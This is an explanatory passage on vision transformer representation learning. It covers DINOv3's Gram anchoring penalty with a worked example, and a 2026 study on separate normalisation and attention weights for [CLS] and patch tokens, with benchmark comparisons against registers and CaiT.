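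**Gram anchoring.** A masked-patch objective may not be enough in very large models. DINOv3's developers found that patch tokens became worse during long training runs in models with more than about 300 million parameters, even though they followed DINOv2's method. Their remedy was to make the relations between patches resemble those in an earlier copy of the model. If each row of $X$ is a patch token scaled to length 1, the matrix $XX^\top$ contains the similarity of every pair of patches. This is called a Gram matrix. One can write the penalty as

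$$\lVert XX^\top-X_0X_0^\top\rVert_F^2$$

where $X_0$ holds the tokens from the earlier copy, and the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose the similarity between a patch of fur and a patch of grass was 0.2 in the earlier copy and is now 0.6. The pair appears twice in the matrix, so it adds 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 to the penalty. If training instead rotates all the token vectors identically, their similarities stay the same and the penalty is zero. *GramLoop* (2026) explains that the individual features can change as long as the relations between patches remain consistent.

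Gram anchoring protects spatial alignment more than content retention, because tokens can keep the right similarities and still lose pixel detail. It also depends on having a good earlier copy of the model. If the sky tokens already resembled the bird tokens in that copy, the penalty would preserve the mistake. In a supervised Base model that Shi and colleagues followed through training, Point-in-Box was about 42% near the start and 44% at the end, so Gram anchoring would have had little worth preserving.

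The extra work is in training, which needs an additional phase and a second copy of the model. With a frozen encoder and more powerful task-specific components, DINOv3 reaches 63.0% on ADE20K segmentation and 66.1 AP on COCO object detection. These scores also reflect the model's size and training data, so they don't isolate the benefit of the penalty, but they show that a very large plain transformer can provide excellent local features.

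**Separate processing of [CLS] and patch tokens.** Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, start from the observation that transformers already tend to separate the two kinds of token. In several trained models, the layer normalisation before attention sharply reduced the similarity between [CLS] and the patches, while the patches stayed similar to one another. Layer normalisation scales each vector entry by the same factor for every token, but this can affect the two kinds of token differently because some entries were large only in patch tokens and others only in [CLS].

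Giving [CLS] and the patches their own normalisation weights in every block makes this separation explicit. In a Large DINOv2 model, this added only 0.05% more parameters and raised the average segmentation score from 64.5% to 65.6%. Also using separate query, key and value matrices in the first third of the blocks raised it to 66.6%. Together, these changes add 8% more parameters but no computation when the model runs, because each token still passes through only one set of weights. A version that separated more of the model had 33% more parameters but scored lower, at 66.1%.

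They also compared this change with registers and with CaiT. In CaiT, patch tokens pass through the main network without [CLS], which then gathers information from them in two final layers. All the models in the table are Large DINOv2 models trained with the same method. The depth task uses indoor scenes, and a lower error is better.

| Version | ImageNet | ADE20K | Cityscapes | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
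| Standard | 85.3% | 45.7% | 64.2% | 0.389 |
| Registers | 85.3% | 45.6% | 64.9% | 0.372 |
| Separate processing | 85.3% | 47.3% | 66.6% | 0.369 |
| Registers and separate processing | 85.3% | 47.5% | 65.9% | 0.367 |
| CaiT | 84.0% | 43.5% | 63.7% | 0.397 |

Separate processing improved segmentation on ADE20K by 1.6 points. Registers brought no gain here, although Darcet and colleagues found a gain of 1.3 points for a model of the same type and size. Both register results are within the 1.4-point margin that Nauen and colleagues estimated for repeated runs on ADE20K, so the effect of registers on this test may be too small to measure reliably. The gain from separate processing is only slightly above that margin, but it is more convincing because Marouani and colleagues found similar gains in two other versions of the model.

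CaiT, which keeps [CLS] out of most of the network, did worse than the standard model on every measure in the table. This result is more surprising, because removing [CLS] should have helped if contact with it were the main reason patch tokens lose local information. Patch tokens seem to benefit from exchanging information with [CLS], as long as the model can treat the two differently.

The benefit of separate processing also depends on the model. In a Huge DINOv2 model, ADE20K segmentation improved by 1.1 points, but Cityscapes segmentation barely changed and object detection became slightly worse. In DeiT-III, which is trained only on image labels, separate processing improved segmentation in the Base model but not in the Large one. Marouani and colleagues suspect that the Large model's patch tokens deteriorate during training because no part of the objective rewards local information.
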